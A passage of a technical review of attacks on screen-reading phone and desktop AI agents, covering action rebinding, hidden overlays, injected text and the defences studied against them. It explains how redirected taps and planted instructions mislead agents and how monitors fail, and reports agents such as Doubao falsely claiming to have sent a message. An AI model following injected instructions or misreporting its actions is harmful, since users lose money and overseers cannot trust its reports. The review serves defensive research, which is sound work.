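Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft had already named the fault as a risk for agents that operate desktop computers and browsers, in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025). In their main example, they asked OpenAI's Operator to enter a blog and summarise its latest post. The button for entering the blog was lined up with a hidden payment form on another site, and Operator's click submitted the form. The researchers attribute this partly to changes that can happen after the screenshot. But in the set-up they describe, the button was already in position over the form, so the trick would have worked even on an agent with no delay. It is closer to the clickjacking that deceives people than to action rebinding. They reported the problem to OpenAI, which has since added mitigations.

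In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that call software tools instead of using a screen. Such an agent might read a calendar with one call and book a meeting with the next, assuming the calendar has not changed in between. They judged that 56 of 66 tasks from an existing benchmark could go wrong in this way. The average time between two such calls was 1.77 seconds. Merging the calls into a single operation, which removed the model's reasoning step between them, reduced that time to 0.08 seconds. A phone agent cannot merge its steps so easily, because it has to see the screen before choosing where to tap.

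*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) describes the closest desktop counterpart to action rebinding. On ten ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 clicked an average of 6.51 seconds after the screenshot (range 3.18 to 13.23 seconds). Xu then had the agent place an order on a test page. In all 45 trials, a hidden window appeared over the order button after the screenshot and caught the click, and the agent reported that it had clicked the order button.

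The same attack worked much less well on other models, catching 57.8 per cent of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-Plus's. The window was placed where Claude clicked, and both models tended to click slightly lower on the page. Xu expects that an attacker who studied each model could correct this by moving the window. Phone apps with large buttons leave more room for error, but a small difference in layout or in the model's aim could still make a redirected tap miss.

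Xu's results also support distinguishing a screen that changes between the agent's look and its tap from a deception that the model can see. A warning dialog in the middle of the screen redirected none of Claude's clicks, because the agent usually stopped and reported that it could not continue.

An attacker on a desktop computer needs a program running in the user's own session, and such a program can often cause harm without an agent. Android's sandbox blocks most of the ways an ordinary app could do such harm directly. An agent's ability to act across apps is therefore more useful to an attacker on a phone than on a desktop.

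### Whether faster models close the gap

Much of the gap comes from the way models produce their answers. A model reads its whole input at once but writes its output one piece, or token, at a time. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, measured this on the specialised AI processor of a phone. One model read 1,473 tokens a second but wrote only 17.9. At that speed, 100 tokens of written reasoning take

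100 ÷ 17.9 = 5.6 seconds

before the agent can tap anything.

Agents that run entirely on a phone are still slow. *PastForward* (2026) reports that the model's part of each step took a median of 8.34 seconds on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, and that a tenth of the steps took more than 10.45 seconds. *MobileExplorer* (2026) reports tens of seconds per step for an on-device agent with a small model. These times are within or above the range of gaps that Qian and colleagues exploited.

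Engineers are quickly shortening the delay between the agent's look and its tap. *MobiInfer* (2026) reduced the time for a one-step task on a phone from 11.47 to 6.83 seconds. Dong and colleagues had the model pick from a short list of labelled actions, usually without writing out its reasoning, and reduced the time per step by up to 85 per cent. A reduction of that size would bring the median delay in *PastForward* down to about 1.3 seconds, though the two studies used different software.

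Server hardware can be faster still. In *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a conventional agent with a seven-billion-parameter model took 207 milliseconds per step on one server processor. The paper's own design, which scores possible actions without generating text, was 2.8 to 4.0 times as fast but less accurate. Neither figure includes the time needed to capture the screenshot, send it to the server and deliver the tap. Agents of similar size on live devices average 2.6 to 10.6 seconds per step, according to figures cited in the paper.

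A gap of 0.2 seconds would make the attack harder but would not rule it out. Xu notes that a desktop computer can display a new window within tens of milliseconds, and the false WeChat page in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues appeared within 50 milliseconds of the app opening. The attacker's main difficulty would be predicting when the agent takes its screenshot. A guess can be wrong by several seconds and still work if the gap is ten seconds, but ordinary variation in phone or network speed could spoil most attempts if it is only 0.2 seconds. However, a late attempt usually does no visible damage, and the attacker gets another chance each time the agent returns to the malicious app for a new step.

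Developers may also use the time they save for longer reasoning or larger models, in which case the gap would shrink less than the hardware allows. A faster agent also leaves its user less time to intervene. Someone who sees a shopping app appear in the middle of a note has several seconds to stop a slow agent, but cannot realistically stop one that taps a fifth of a second later.

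## Defences inside the agent

Even a slow agent can avoid tapping a screen that has changed if the software that delivers the tap checks the screen again first and cancels the tap if anything is different. An agent's maker can add this check without changing Android or the model.

### Looking again just before the tap

Xu built such a check for desktop agents. Before each click, the software takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one given to the model. It cancels the click if the area around the click position looks different, if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably, or if a new window's title contains a word such as "warning".

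The check cancelled the click in all 180 trials in which a visible window appeared after the screenshot. It added less than 0.1 seconds per click and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack. The perfect score is partly due to easy cases, because half of the trials used a small banner or a dialog box, and neither had redirected any of Claude's clicks when the defence was off.

False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem on phones. Xu set the limits on a quiet Ubuntu desktop, where less than 0.05 per cent of the pixels changed each second. On a phone display of 1080 by 2400 pixels, 0.2 per cent is about 5,200 pixels, or a square 72 pixels wide. A video, a moving advertisement or an incoming notification could easily exceed that, and the agent would then have to spend several more seconds choosing its action again. The tasks from which *MobileProbe* draws its test cases average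 about 28 steps. If each step had just a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one interruption in such a task would be

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁸ = 25%

An attacker could still change the screen between the check and the click, but would have less than a tenth of a second instead of several seconds. A transparent layer is a more serious problem because it changes no pixels. Xu placed one over a web page in 45 trials, and the check failed to detect it, with the only alarm caused by an unrelated browser animation. A transparent overlay on a phone should defeat the check too.

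Checking which app is in the foreground is simpler, and animations don't affect it. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the foreground app before and after each action, and keeping a list of the apps a task should need. They give no measurements. To stop action rebinding, the software has to make this check before it sends the tap, because afterwards the shopping app may already have accepted the purchase. It also has to cancel the tap itself, which the app restriction that Qian and colleagues tested did not do.

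An overlay does not trigger this check, because the app underneath remains in the foreground.

### Naming the target of a tap

Qian and colleagues attribute redirected taps to the lack of a connection between the agent's choice and the app that receives the tap. An agent that runs as an accessibility service can connect the two by sending Android a request to activate a particular element. If Alice's chat has left the screen, the request should fail rather than press whatever replaced it. The request should also bypass a transparent overlay.

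The agent must keep the interface element as its target until it acts, instead of converting the element to coordinates as Droidrun and AppAgent did. No published experiment appears to have tested targeting elements by name as a defence.

Named targets make an agent less versatile, because some apps provide no usable element names. An overlay that disturbs the tree can also stop the agent from finding the element. For most users, a failed task is better than an unintended payment, but they will stop using an agent that often fails.

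The software has to check the app's internal name as well as name the password field, because naming the field does not help if the agent has already accepted a false login page. A malicious app can copy WeChat's icon and visible name, but it can't share WeChat's internal name while the real app is installed. A repackaged app that replaces the original can keep the internal name, so the software would also need to check the developer's digital signature.

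### Comparing the screenshot with the tree

A hidden instruction in the accessibility tree has no matching words in the screenshot, and faint text in an overlay may have no matching entry in the tree. Software that compared the screenshot with the tree could flag either. Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend such a comparison but did not test it. They tested a weaker defence that gave the model both sources and relied on it to detect any difference.

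Adding screenshots helped in some configurations of MobileRun and not in others, as the earlier overall averages show. It did little when the planted text was in the tree but not on the screen, which is where it should have helped most. Gemma 4 followed the text in nine of ten trials without screenshots and all ten with them, while Qwen 3.6 followed it in seven without and six with. Screenshots were more useful against instructions in notifications, where successful attacks fell from five in ten to none on Qwen and from ten to six on Gemma. Screenshots may make notifications easier for the model to recognise, but the samples are too small to be sure.

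A strict software comparison of the screen and the accessibility tree would also raise false alarms, because developers give icons spoken descriptions that never appear on the screen, and pictures often contain words that are not in the tree. The comparison would miss a transparent overlay with no text, which appears in neither source.

### Cleaning the image

Zhang and colleagues suggest countering faint text by raising the contrast of each screenshot before the model receives it, which may make the text either obvious or unreadable. Only making it unreadable protects the model directly. The models they tested could already read very faint text, so making it clearer could help the attacker. Clearer text is useful if separate software looks for it and raises an alarm. A filter that erases faint text would also remove some legitimate content, such as greyed-out buttons that show an option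 is unavailable.

Masking the corners has a much smaller downside. On the Pixel 4, the four hidden areas make up about 0.6 per cent of the screenshot, and a legitimate app has no reason to put information where the user can't see it. Zhang and colleagues call masking a workaround because the screenshot still doesn't match the display, but it should stop attackers from hiding prompts in the corners.

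Attacks on saved screenshots and typed text have cleaner solutions, which some agents already use. MobA saves no screenshot file on the phone, and AppAgent does not broadcast what it types. Open-AutoGLM encodes text before passing it to the computer's command line, so the computer does not run the text as a command. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, each of these agents resisted the corresponding attack. Other developers can copy these designs without having to make the model better at recognising deception.

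### Labelling text with its source

Deivasigamani and colleagues propose labelling each screen element with its source app, its place in the interface and whether the user could see it. The label has to stay with the text when the agent summarises it or stores it in memory. Otherwise an instruction from an untrusted app's overlay can reappear a few steps later as part of the agent's own plan. They also want the component that carries out actions to check each one itself instead of trusting the planner.

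With these labels, an agent could ignore a strip over Alice's chat because it came from a music player. An agent that sees only a flattened screenshot lacks the information to make the labels. The labels also help little against a false dialog in a repackaged app, because the dialog comes from the app the user asked for. Deivasigamani and colleagues describe all of this as a design recommendation and have not tested it across their benchmark.

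### Making the model harder to mislead

Warnings are the easiest defence to add but among the least dependable. *LaSM* (Yan, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models closed a pop-up instead of clicking elsewhere. When the pop-ups were unrelated to the user's request, a direct warning raised the rate from 18.9 to 39.5 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B but lowered it from 68.6 to 28.7 per cent for LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B.

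In another prompt, the researchers told the model to close the page if nothing on it was useful. Qwen then closed 96.3 per cent of these pop-ups, but every test image contained one, so a model that always pressed the cross would have scored perfectly. The prompt was less reliable on screens with other usable buttons.

LaSM changes the model's internal calculations. A vision-language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and Yan and colleagues found that strengthening some of the middle ones increased the model's attention to the button that closes a pop-up. They multiply the weights in those layers by a factor slightly above one, without retraining the model. The factor has to be precise. In one test on Qwen2-VL-7B, the defence rate was 29 per cent with a factor of 1.05, 95 per cent with 1.10, and 16 per cent with 1.30.

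The gains were smaller over whole tasks. The researchers took 224 Android tasks that the agent model OS-Atlas-Pro-7B could complete without errors, and added a pop-up at one step of each. With the pop-up at the top of the screen, the model completed 18.75 per cent of the tasks without a defence, 24.55 per cent with a warning and 30.36 per cent with LaSM, but only 26.34 per cent with both.

LaSM also caused mistakes elsewhere in the tasks. It closed the pop-up in about 94 tasks but finished only 68, while the unmodified model closed it in 44 and finished 42. LaSM was less effective on some newer models, raising the defence rate of MAI-UI-8B only from 15.2 to 29.9 per cent. It does not distinguish a malicious pop-up from a genuine login request. Yan and colleagues leave that distinction to the model's own understanding.

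Reflection, in which an agent reviews its own steps, and longer reasoning are defences that need no access to the model's weights. In *GhostEI-Bench*, Chen and colleagues tested each on two models, using the same 110 cases as before.

| Model and addition | Full or partial attack successes | Tasks completed | Benign failures | Vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reflection | 45 → 39 | 38 → 42 | 28 → 30 | 54.9 → 48.8% |
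| GPT-5-chat-latest, reflection | 35 → 27 | 50 → 52 | 26 → 32 | 41.7 → 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 36 → 30 | 55 → 45 | 20 → 35 | 40.0 → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 43 → 51 | 37 → 32 | 32 → 25 | 55.1 → 60.0% |

With reflection, six fewer attacks succeeded against one model and eight fewer against the other, and neither model completed fewer tasks. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, though both are in the same direction. With reasoning, six fewer attacks succeeded against Gemini, but it also completed ten fewer tasks, so it mainly became less capable. Claude became more vulnerable with reasoning. Attacks succeeded far less often against GPT-5 without reflection or reasoning, so the choice of model mattered more than reflection.

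An agent can resist an attack and still complete the user's task. In *MobileWorldSafety*, by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the planted text in 120 tasks and resisted it in 63. It completed the user's request in 53 of those 63. A good defence should therefore increase the number of tasks the agent finishes safely, which a low attack success rate alone does not show.

### Checking actions against the request

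A separate program can check the agent's actions independently of the agent's model. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed rules with a second model. The rules check for changed system files and sensitive information such as card numbers, while the second model examines the agent's screens and actions for risks that depend on context. In the main tests, an alarm from either part marked a run as unsafe.

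The researchers tested the system on 102 safe and 102 unsafe runs covering many kinds of risk, not just attacks by other apps. Its best accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, was 71.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same model without the rules reached 60.2 per cent, and an older set of rules without a model reached 54.5 per cent.

Sun and colleagues report an F1 score of 73.0, which combines missed risks and false alarms. If the score treats unsafe runs as the ones to detect, as is usual, the figures imply that the system caught about 78 of the 102 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 34 of the safe ones. In ordinary use, most runs would be safe. If one in 100 were unsafe, the system would raise about eight correct alarms and 330 false ones per 1,000 runs.

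The system was also poor at identifying the step at which a run became unsafe. Its best score was 31.4, where 100 means finding the exact step every time. An agent needs this information before it acts, because noticing a problem after a message has been sent does not unsend it.

Narrower rules may work better. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest that if an agent opens Android's settings while summarising a note, this should trigger a check or a question to the user. A rule that blocked this would have stopped all their attempts to obtain the build number. It would not stop an attack that stays in the expected app, such as the false suggestion to add a keyword to a Mastodon filter.

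Checking the model's stated plan doesn't stop action rebinding, because the plan is correct. The check has to cover the app and button that will actually receive the tap.

### Asking the user

Confirmation can avoid these problems by leaving the decision to a person, but the model usually decides when to ask. Zhang and colleagues point out that it bases this decision on the same screen the attacker has manipulated. If planted text presents a payment as a routine step, the model may not ask the user to approve it.

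Some papers conclude that whether to ask the user for approval should depend on what an action does. Fixed software could require approval for every payment, deletion or message to a new contact. But it would first have to know that a tap will do one of these things, which is difficult when it has only the tap's coordinates. In action rebinding, the agent's record can describe a tap on a button for a new note when the tap actually makes a purchase, so a rule that relies on this record would let the purchase through. The software therefore has to identify the real target of a tap to request approval reliably.

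The agent must not answer confirmation requests itself. Many apps already ask for confirmation before deleting files, but this protects the user only if the user is the one who responds. The action rebinding experiments showed that a malicious app can prepare an agent to accept such a dialog.

Even when a person answers, they may not see what they are approving. As in *Cloak and Dagger*, an overlay could leave the approval button visible and hide the recipient or the amount. If the agent runs from a computer, it can ask there, where the phone's overlays cannot cover the question. An agent that asks on the phone needs Android to keep overlays off its window.

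The software should show the user the recipient, the amount or the full message as the app will receive it, not the model's summary, because a misled model might describe a transfer to a stranger as paying a bill.

Asking the user to confirm an action also gives an attacker more time to change the screen. If the user takes 20 seconds to read the question, that adds 20 seconds between the agent's look at the screen and its tap. The agent's software needs to check the screen again after the user approves, and ask again if the details have changed.

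Frequent questions lead people to press familiar buttons without thinking, which is the weakness the first tapjacking attacks exploited. An agent that asked about every alarm from a system like *OS-Sentinel* would interrupt about a third of safe runs. Asking only before payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo would reduce the number of questions, but the agent would then make small harmful changes without asking.

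### Which defence addresses which attack

In the table, T marks a judgement based on a test, and A marks one based on argument. The screen-comparison tests used desktop computers. "Late" means the defence works only if the false content appears after the agent captures the screen.

| Defence | Visible instruction or forged button | Hidden text | Transparent overlay | False screen or dialog | Screen switched before the tap |
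|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing screens before the tap | Late (T) | No (A) | No (T) | Late (A) | Yes (T) |
| Checking the foreground app | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) | Partly (A) | Yes (A) |
| Activating a named element in a named app | No (A) | No (A) | Yes (A) | Partly (A) | Yes (A) |
| Giving the model both screenshot and tree | Mixed (T) | No (T) | No (T) | No (T) | No (T) |
| Comparing screenshot and tree by software | Partly (A) | Partly (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) |
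| Filtering faint text, masking corners | No (A) | Partly (A) | No (A) | No (A) | No (A) |
| Labelling text with its source app | Partly (A) | Partly (A) | No (A) | Partly (A) | No (A) |
| Reflection | Slightly (T) | Unknown | No (A) | Unknown | No (A) |
| LaSM | Partly (T) | Unknown | No (A) | Unknown | No (A) |
| Checking actions against the request | Partly (A) | Partly (A) | No (A) | Partly (A) | No (A) |
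| Asking the user | Partly (A) | Partly (A) | No (A) | Partly (A) | Only if software knows the real target (A) |

An agent's maker would need at least two kinds of defence, one to help the model reject false text and one to check that its taps are not redirected, because neither addresses both problems.

The favourable test results all come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Since *MobileProbe*'s rewritten attacks worked much better than ready-made ones, a defence tested only against ready-made attacks could appear far more effective than it is.

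In fixed tests, agents can also fail to encounter the attack. When a security expert chose where to place each attack in advance, the three agents in *MobileProbe* never encountered it in 12.0 to 22.9 per cent of tasks. Choosing the place from each agent's own earlier route reduced this to between 3.6 and 6.0 per cent. The agent with the small GUI-Owl model missed the most expert-placed attacks because it strayed from the expected route more often. Counting those misses as successful defences would overstate security most for the agent that was worst at navigating.

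## Defences in the operating system

A screenshot does not show which app drew each part of the screen, but Android records which app owns each window and controls where every tap goes. It could therefore leave other apps' windows out of the agent's screenshots or block taps that would reach the wrong app. An agent's developer cannot do either on its own. So far, Google has mainly moved the agent's work to a separate display.

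### A separate display for the agent

A virtual display works like a screen, but its contents do not appear on the phone's own display unless the user asks. Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for developers, describes a framework that gives an assistant a virtual display. The assistant requests a session for up to six named apps, which it operates one after another. Android asks the user for permission and starts the apps on the virtual display. Android then sends the assistant screenshots and carries out the assistant's taps, swipes and typing.

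Only assistants preinstalled by a phone's maker can use the framework. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) documents this restriction in Android's code: an app can hold the necessary permission only if the operating system already lists its digital signature. Gemini's screen automation is Google's example of an agent that works on a virtual display.

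If a malicious app can draw only on the main display, an agent on a virtual display will not see the app's instructions, and a transparent overlay cannot catch the agent's taps. Google does not document whether apps are restricted in this way. Its guide calls the virtual display secure but does not mention overlays. The help page for Gemini's screen automation and *Android’s Agentic Future*, Google's post about the security of Gemini on Android, do not mention them either. The post says that Google is building new safeguards into Android against prompt injection, but does not describe them.

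*android intelligent os core modules* (utzcoz, 2026), a reading of Android's source code, reports that Android turns animations off on the virtual display and stops apps there from stealing the input focus. Turning animations off should also defeat TapTrap on that display, since the attack depends on a slow fade. The security measures utzcoz lists do not include a rule about overlays.

In what the code calls strict mode, Android opens only the apps named for the session. This should stop action rebinding, because Android would not open any other app. The restriction would not help if the user's task involved both the malicious app and its target, because both would be allowed.

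utzcoz also found an older mode that admits every app except the one that displays Android's permission requests. It is unclear which mode phones now use, though Google says that Gemini can access only the apps the user allows, which fits strict mode. The code may also have changed since March 2026. At that time it allowed five sessions at once, whereas Google's guide allows one.

### Doubao's virtual display

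ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant also runs apps on a virtual display, and researchers have shown that another app can reach that display. Zhu and colleagues report that Doubao is built into the Nubia M153 phone, where it has a system permission to inject taps. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists further permissions to read the screen's contents and to rearrange or close other apps' tasks. The paper calls this combination "God Mode" because anyone who took over the agent would control most of the phone.

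One attack used an app with both the overlay permission and an accessibility service. The app waited for Gmail to open and checked which display it was on. When Doubao opened Gmail on the virtual display, the app covered it with a false notice that the connection was slow, with a button to refresh the page. Doubao treated refreshing as a necessary step before summarising the user's email, and pressed the button.

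The notice would not have appeared if the user had opened Gmail on the main display. The attacker could use large, readable text because the user was not normally looking at the screen where it appeared. Google lets users watch Gemini's virtual display live, but only those who do would have a chance of noticing a similar attack.

Zou and colleagues report a single demonstration of this attack, without a success rate. The malicious app also had an accessibility service, so the test does not show whether the overlay permission alone would have been enough. Google's framework is separate from ByteDance's and may block the attack. But the demonstration shows that a virtual display is not sufficient protection, and that Google would need to state which apps can draw on its version.

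Doubao refused to delete email or transfer money, and its makers had removed support for some banking and messaging apps. It could not capture screenshots of a window marked as secure, even though its permissions include one for capturing secure video output. It would still open counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail.

### Screenshots without other apps' windows

Android could also protect an agent on the main display by building the agent's screenshot from only the target app's layers. The user would still see the strip across Alice's chat, but the screenshot would omit it, along with any faint text in another app's overlay.

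Since Android 14, accessibility services have been able to take a screenshot of a single window instead of the whole display, which should leave out anything other apps have drawn over that window. No published study appears to have tested this as a defence for phone agents. Research agents that connect through ADB generally capture the whole display.

Zhang and colleagues propose "protected" screenshots, which would stay in memory so that a malicious app could not alter a saved file. This would not protect against overlays, because the screenshot would still include any overlay on the display.

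Removing overlays from the screenshot could make one attack easier. If an opaque overlay covers the send button, the agent would see the button underneath and tap it, but the overlay would receive the tap. To prevent this, Android would have to send the tap to the window it had shown the agent.

A screenshot of a single window also does not show which app owns it, so a fake WeChat login page would look just as convincing without overlays. Android could attach a list of windows to each screenshot, naming the app that owns each window and the developer who signed that app. An agent's software could then refuse to type a WeChat password into any other app. It could also use the list for the source labels that Deivasigamani and colleagues propose.

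Google does not appear to provide such a list with its screenshots. In the code that utzcoz examined, the assistant's screenshot function returns only an image. Android tracks which apps are running on the virtual display, but it sends this information to the home screen app, which can mark those apps for the user.

A record of window owners doesn't show who wrote the text in a window, which can come from many people. If a stranger sends the user a message with a planted instruction, WindowManager lists only the messaging app as the owner of the window that displays it. *AOHP* (2026), an open-source project that builds an agent layer into Android, tracks sensitive data as it moves between app screens, files and requests for the user's approval. Unlike a record of window owners, this kind of tracking can follow information after it leaves a window.

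### Hiding overlays during a task

A simpler approach would be for Android to hide all ordinary overlays while an agent works. Individual apps can already request this for their own screens. Doing so for an agent's whole task would also protect the agent in apps whose developers had not requested it. Google documents no such function for agents.

Hiding overlays on the main display would leave the user without chat bubbles, floating music players and night-time dimmers until the task was finished. In tests by Zou and colleagues, Doubao needed more than seven minutes for an average task. Hiding overlays on a virtual display would have almost no effect on the user, because nobody is watching that screen.

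### Taps tied to a window

An agent's tap command usually contains two coordinates. Android could require the command to also identify the window that the agent saw at those coordinates. Android would then deliver the tap only if that window was still on top there. Otherwise, it would cancel the tap and tell the agent to look again.

Because Android would make this check while delivering the tap, it would also close the brief gap left by a check in the agent's own software.

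Google's framework does not seem to work this way. The tap function that utzcoz lists takes only a horizontal and a vertical position. The framework does tell the assistant when the screen should have settled, but it relies on a timer and does not compare the screen before and after. It waits two seconds after a tap, or three after opening an app, and sends the signal if there has been no further input. An app could change its screen after the signal, while the model was still choosing its next action.

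Checking the window's owner would stop both action rebinding and transparent overlays, since each sends the tap to an app the agent did not choose. It would not stop an app from swapping two buttons in its own window. To prevent that, Android would also have to check whether the content had changed, which would bring back false alarms. An attacker could still make every tap fail by repeatedly placing a window over the button, but this would only stop the agent from finishing its task.

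### Functions in place of screens

Much of this protection would be unnecessary if agents did not have to use screens. Android's AppFunctions let an app offer specific actions, such as creating a note or searching email, that an agent can call directly.

In an example from Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a user asks an agent to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, receives the message as text, and passes the ingredients to a function in the shopping list app. An overlay cannot affect either call, because the agent takes no screenshot and sends no tap.

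The developer writes each function and describes what it does. Android keeps an index of these descriptions, which the agent searches for a suitable function. Before passing on a call, Android checks that the agent has permission to make it and that the function is switched on. According to utzcoz, Android also checks the agent's signature against a list of approved agents and keeps a record of calls for seven days.

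AppFunctions require Android 16 or later, and few agents can use them. Google's developer reference, *android.app.appfunctions*, describes the feature as a beta for "trusted, system-privileged applications". In February 2026, Google said Gemini could already use functions in calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several makers, and could find pictures in Samsung Gallery. For other developers, the connection to Gemini was still in a private preview in May. They can now apply for a developer preview in which they publish their functions as "connected apps".

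Gemini uses a connected app instead of screen automation when the app can complete the task, according to Google's help page. Screen automation does not work on apps that are available as connected apps. An overlay therefore cannot interfere with Gemini's work in those apps, whether or not the virtual display blocks overlays.

Functions do not prevent every prompt injection. If Lisa's email contains a planted instruction, the search function delivers it to the model along with the recipe. A malicious app that was allowed to offer functions could also put instructions in the functions' descriptions, or in the general guidance that developers can write for agents. MobileRun's guidance file poses a similar risk, and Deivasigamani and colleagues tampered with it in one of their attacks. No one appears to have published a comparable test of AppFunctions. For now, Google limits the risk by controlling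 which apps can take part.

### A system built entirely on structured calls

Zou and colleagues propose a more thorough redesign, called Aura, in which agents communicate through structured messages instead of reading screens. A system agent interprets the user's request and plans the steps, but it cannot operate other apps. Each app supplies its own agent, which runs in that app's sandbox and receives only the details it needs. The Agent Kernel, a protected part of the operating system, checks every message between agents.

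Each agent has a digital identity card, defined as

*C* = Sign(*D* ∥ *K* ∥ *S*ₘₐₓ)

*D* identifies the developer, app and user, and *K* is the agent's public key, which others use to verify its messages. *S*ₘₐₓ lists everything the agent may ever request. The symbol ∥ joins the three items, and a central registry signs the result. A counterfeit WeChat could copy the real app's icon but could not produce its signed card. If a calculator's *S*ₘₐₓ did not include the user's contacts, the Agent Kernel would refuse its agent's request for them, even if planted text had caused the request.

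The Agent Kernel also marks information from outside sources as tainted, and anything the agent derives from it keeps the mark. For example, the agent could not use an account number from an email in a payment until the user had approved it, even if the model treated the email as genuine.

The researchers compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, an existing set of safety tests for phone agents. Thirty-five were ordinary tasks, and 45 carried a risk of harm.

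| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time for an ordinary task | Risky tasks with a harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, standard | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 441 seconds | 19 of 45 (42.2%) |
| Doubao, Pro | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 513 seconds | 18 of 45 (40.0%) |
| Aura | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | 69 seconds | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |

These results provide little evidence about overlays. Only ten of the risky tasks involved prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Aura's entire advantage on the risky tasks came from those involving other problems, such as private information, bias and unethical requests. Aura should resist a malicious app's overlay because its agents do not read the screen, but the evaluation did not test this.

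The comparison on ordinary tasks also favoured Aura, which ran on a simulated phone with functions the researchers wrote for the apps, while Doubao had to navigate real screens. Aura used Gemini 3 Flash, so the difference in models may also have affected the results.

Some of Doubao's failures show an advantage of structured calls. On a phone without a SIM card, both versions reported that they had sent a text message, although the screen showed that it had failed. A function can return a clear error in that case. In another task, a list of Bluetooth devices kept refreshing while Doubao was trying to use it, whereas a function can return a fixed list. But Aura had two failures of its own. In one, the model that checks actions blocked a harmless request. In the other, the system agent repeated the same call until it ran out of time.

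### Whether app makers will offer functions

Structured calls work only if app makers supply them, and many have reasons not to. Zou and colleagues point out that large apps such as WeChat and Taobao earn money from the time people spend in them. An agent that makes a purchase through a structured call skips the recommendations and advertisements a person would see in the app.

Functions let the app maker decide what an agent can do. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are fully in control with AppFunctions, whereas the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control. Computer Control also requires no changes to the target app, so an agent may operate an app's screens even if the maker declines to offer functions. This gives the maker some incentive to offer them.

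Agents will have to keep reading screens until most apps let them call the functions that users need. An agent that calls functions in three apps but reads the screen of a fourth is still exposed to overlays.

### What disabled users need

A blanket ban on overlays or screen access would make phones unusable for many disabled people, because screen readers have to read every window and magnifiers have to draw over other apps.

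A virtual display avoids most of this conflict, because accessibility services can continue to work normally on the main display. If Android keeps them off the agent's display, a blind user may be unable to check what the agent is doing or take over from it, but if Android allows them all, a malicious one could follow the agent there, as happened with Doubao.

Android 16 already distinguishes between accessibility services declared as tools for disabled users and all others. Android could give only the declared tools access to the agent's display. This would make Google's checks on false declarations more important, since a malicious app that passed those checks could watch the agent and draw over its display. Google's guide to Computer Control does not cover accessibility services.

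### Whether independent agents will be shut out

Agents that come with the phone now get the best protections, so anyone who prefers an independent developer's agent has to accept a less secure arrangement. Independent agents cannot use Computer Control and generally cannot call AppFunctions. Because Google Play limits the use of accessibility services, these agents usually have to rely on ADB or be installed from outside the store.

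These rules also favour Google, which makes both Android and Gemini. Google says it wants Android to be an open platform where outside developers and phone makers can build trusted agents. In February, it said it hoped to bring its agent features to more developers and manufacturers in Android 17. But its guide still limits Computer Control to preinstalled assistants.

That limit makes sense for security, because a banking trojan could do great damage if it could run other apps on a display the user was not watching. People who turned on an accessibility service for a fake drama app might well grant permission for this too.

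That reason does not apply to every protection. An agent with an accessibility service can already read and operate other apps. Telling it which app owns each window, or cancelling its tap when a different app has appeared at that spot, would give it little or no extra power. Google could offer both protections to independent agents without giving them access to Computer Control.
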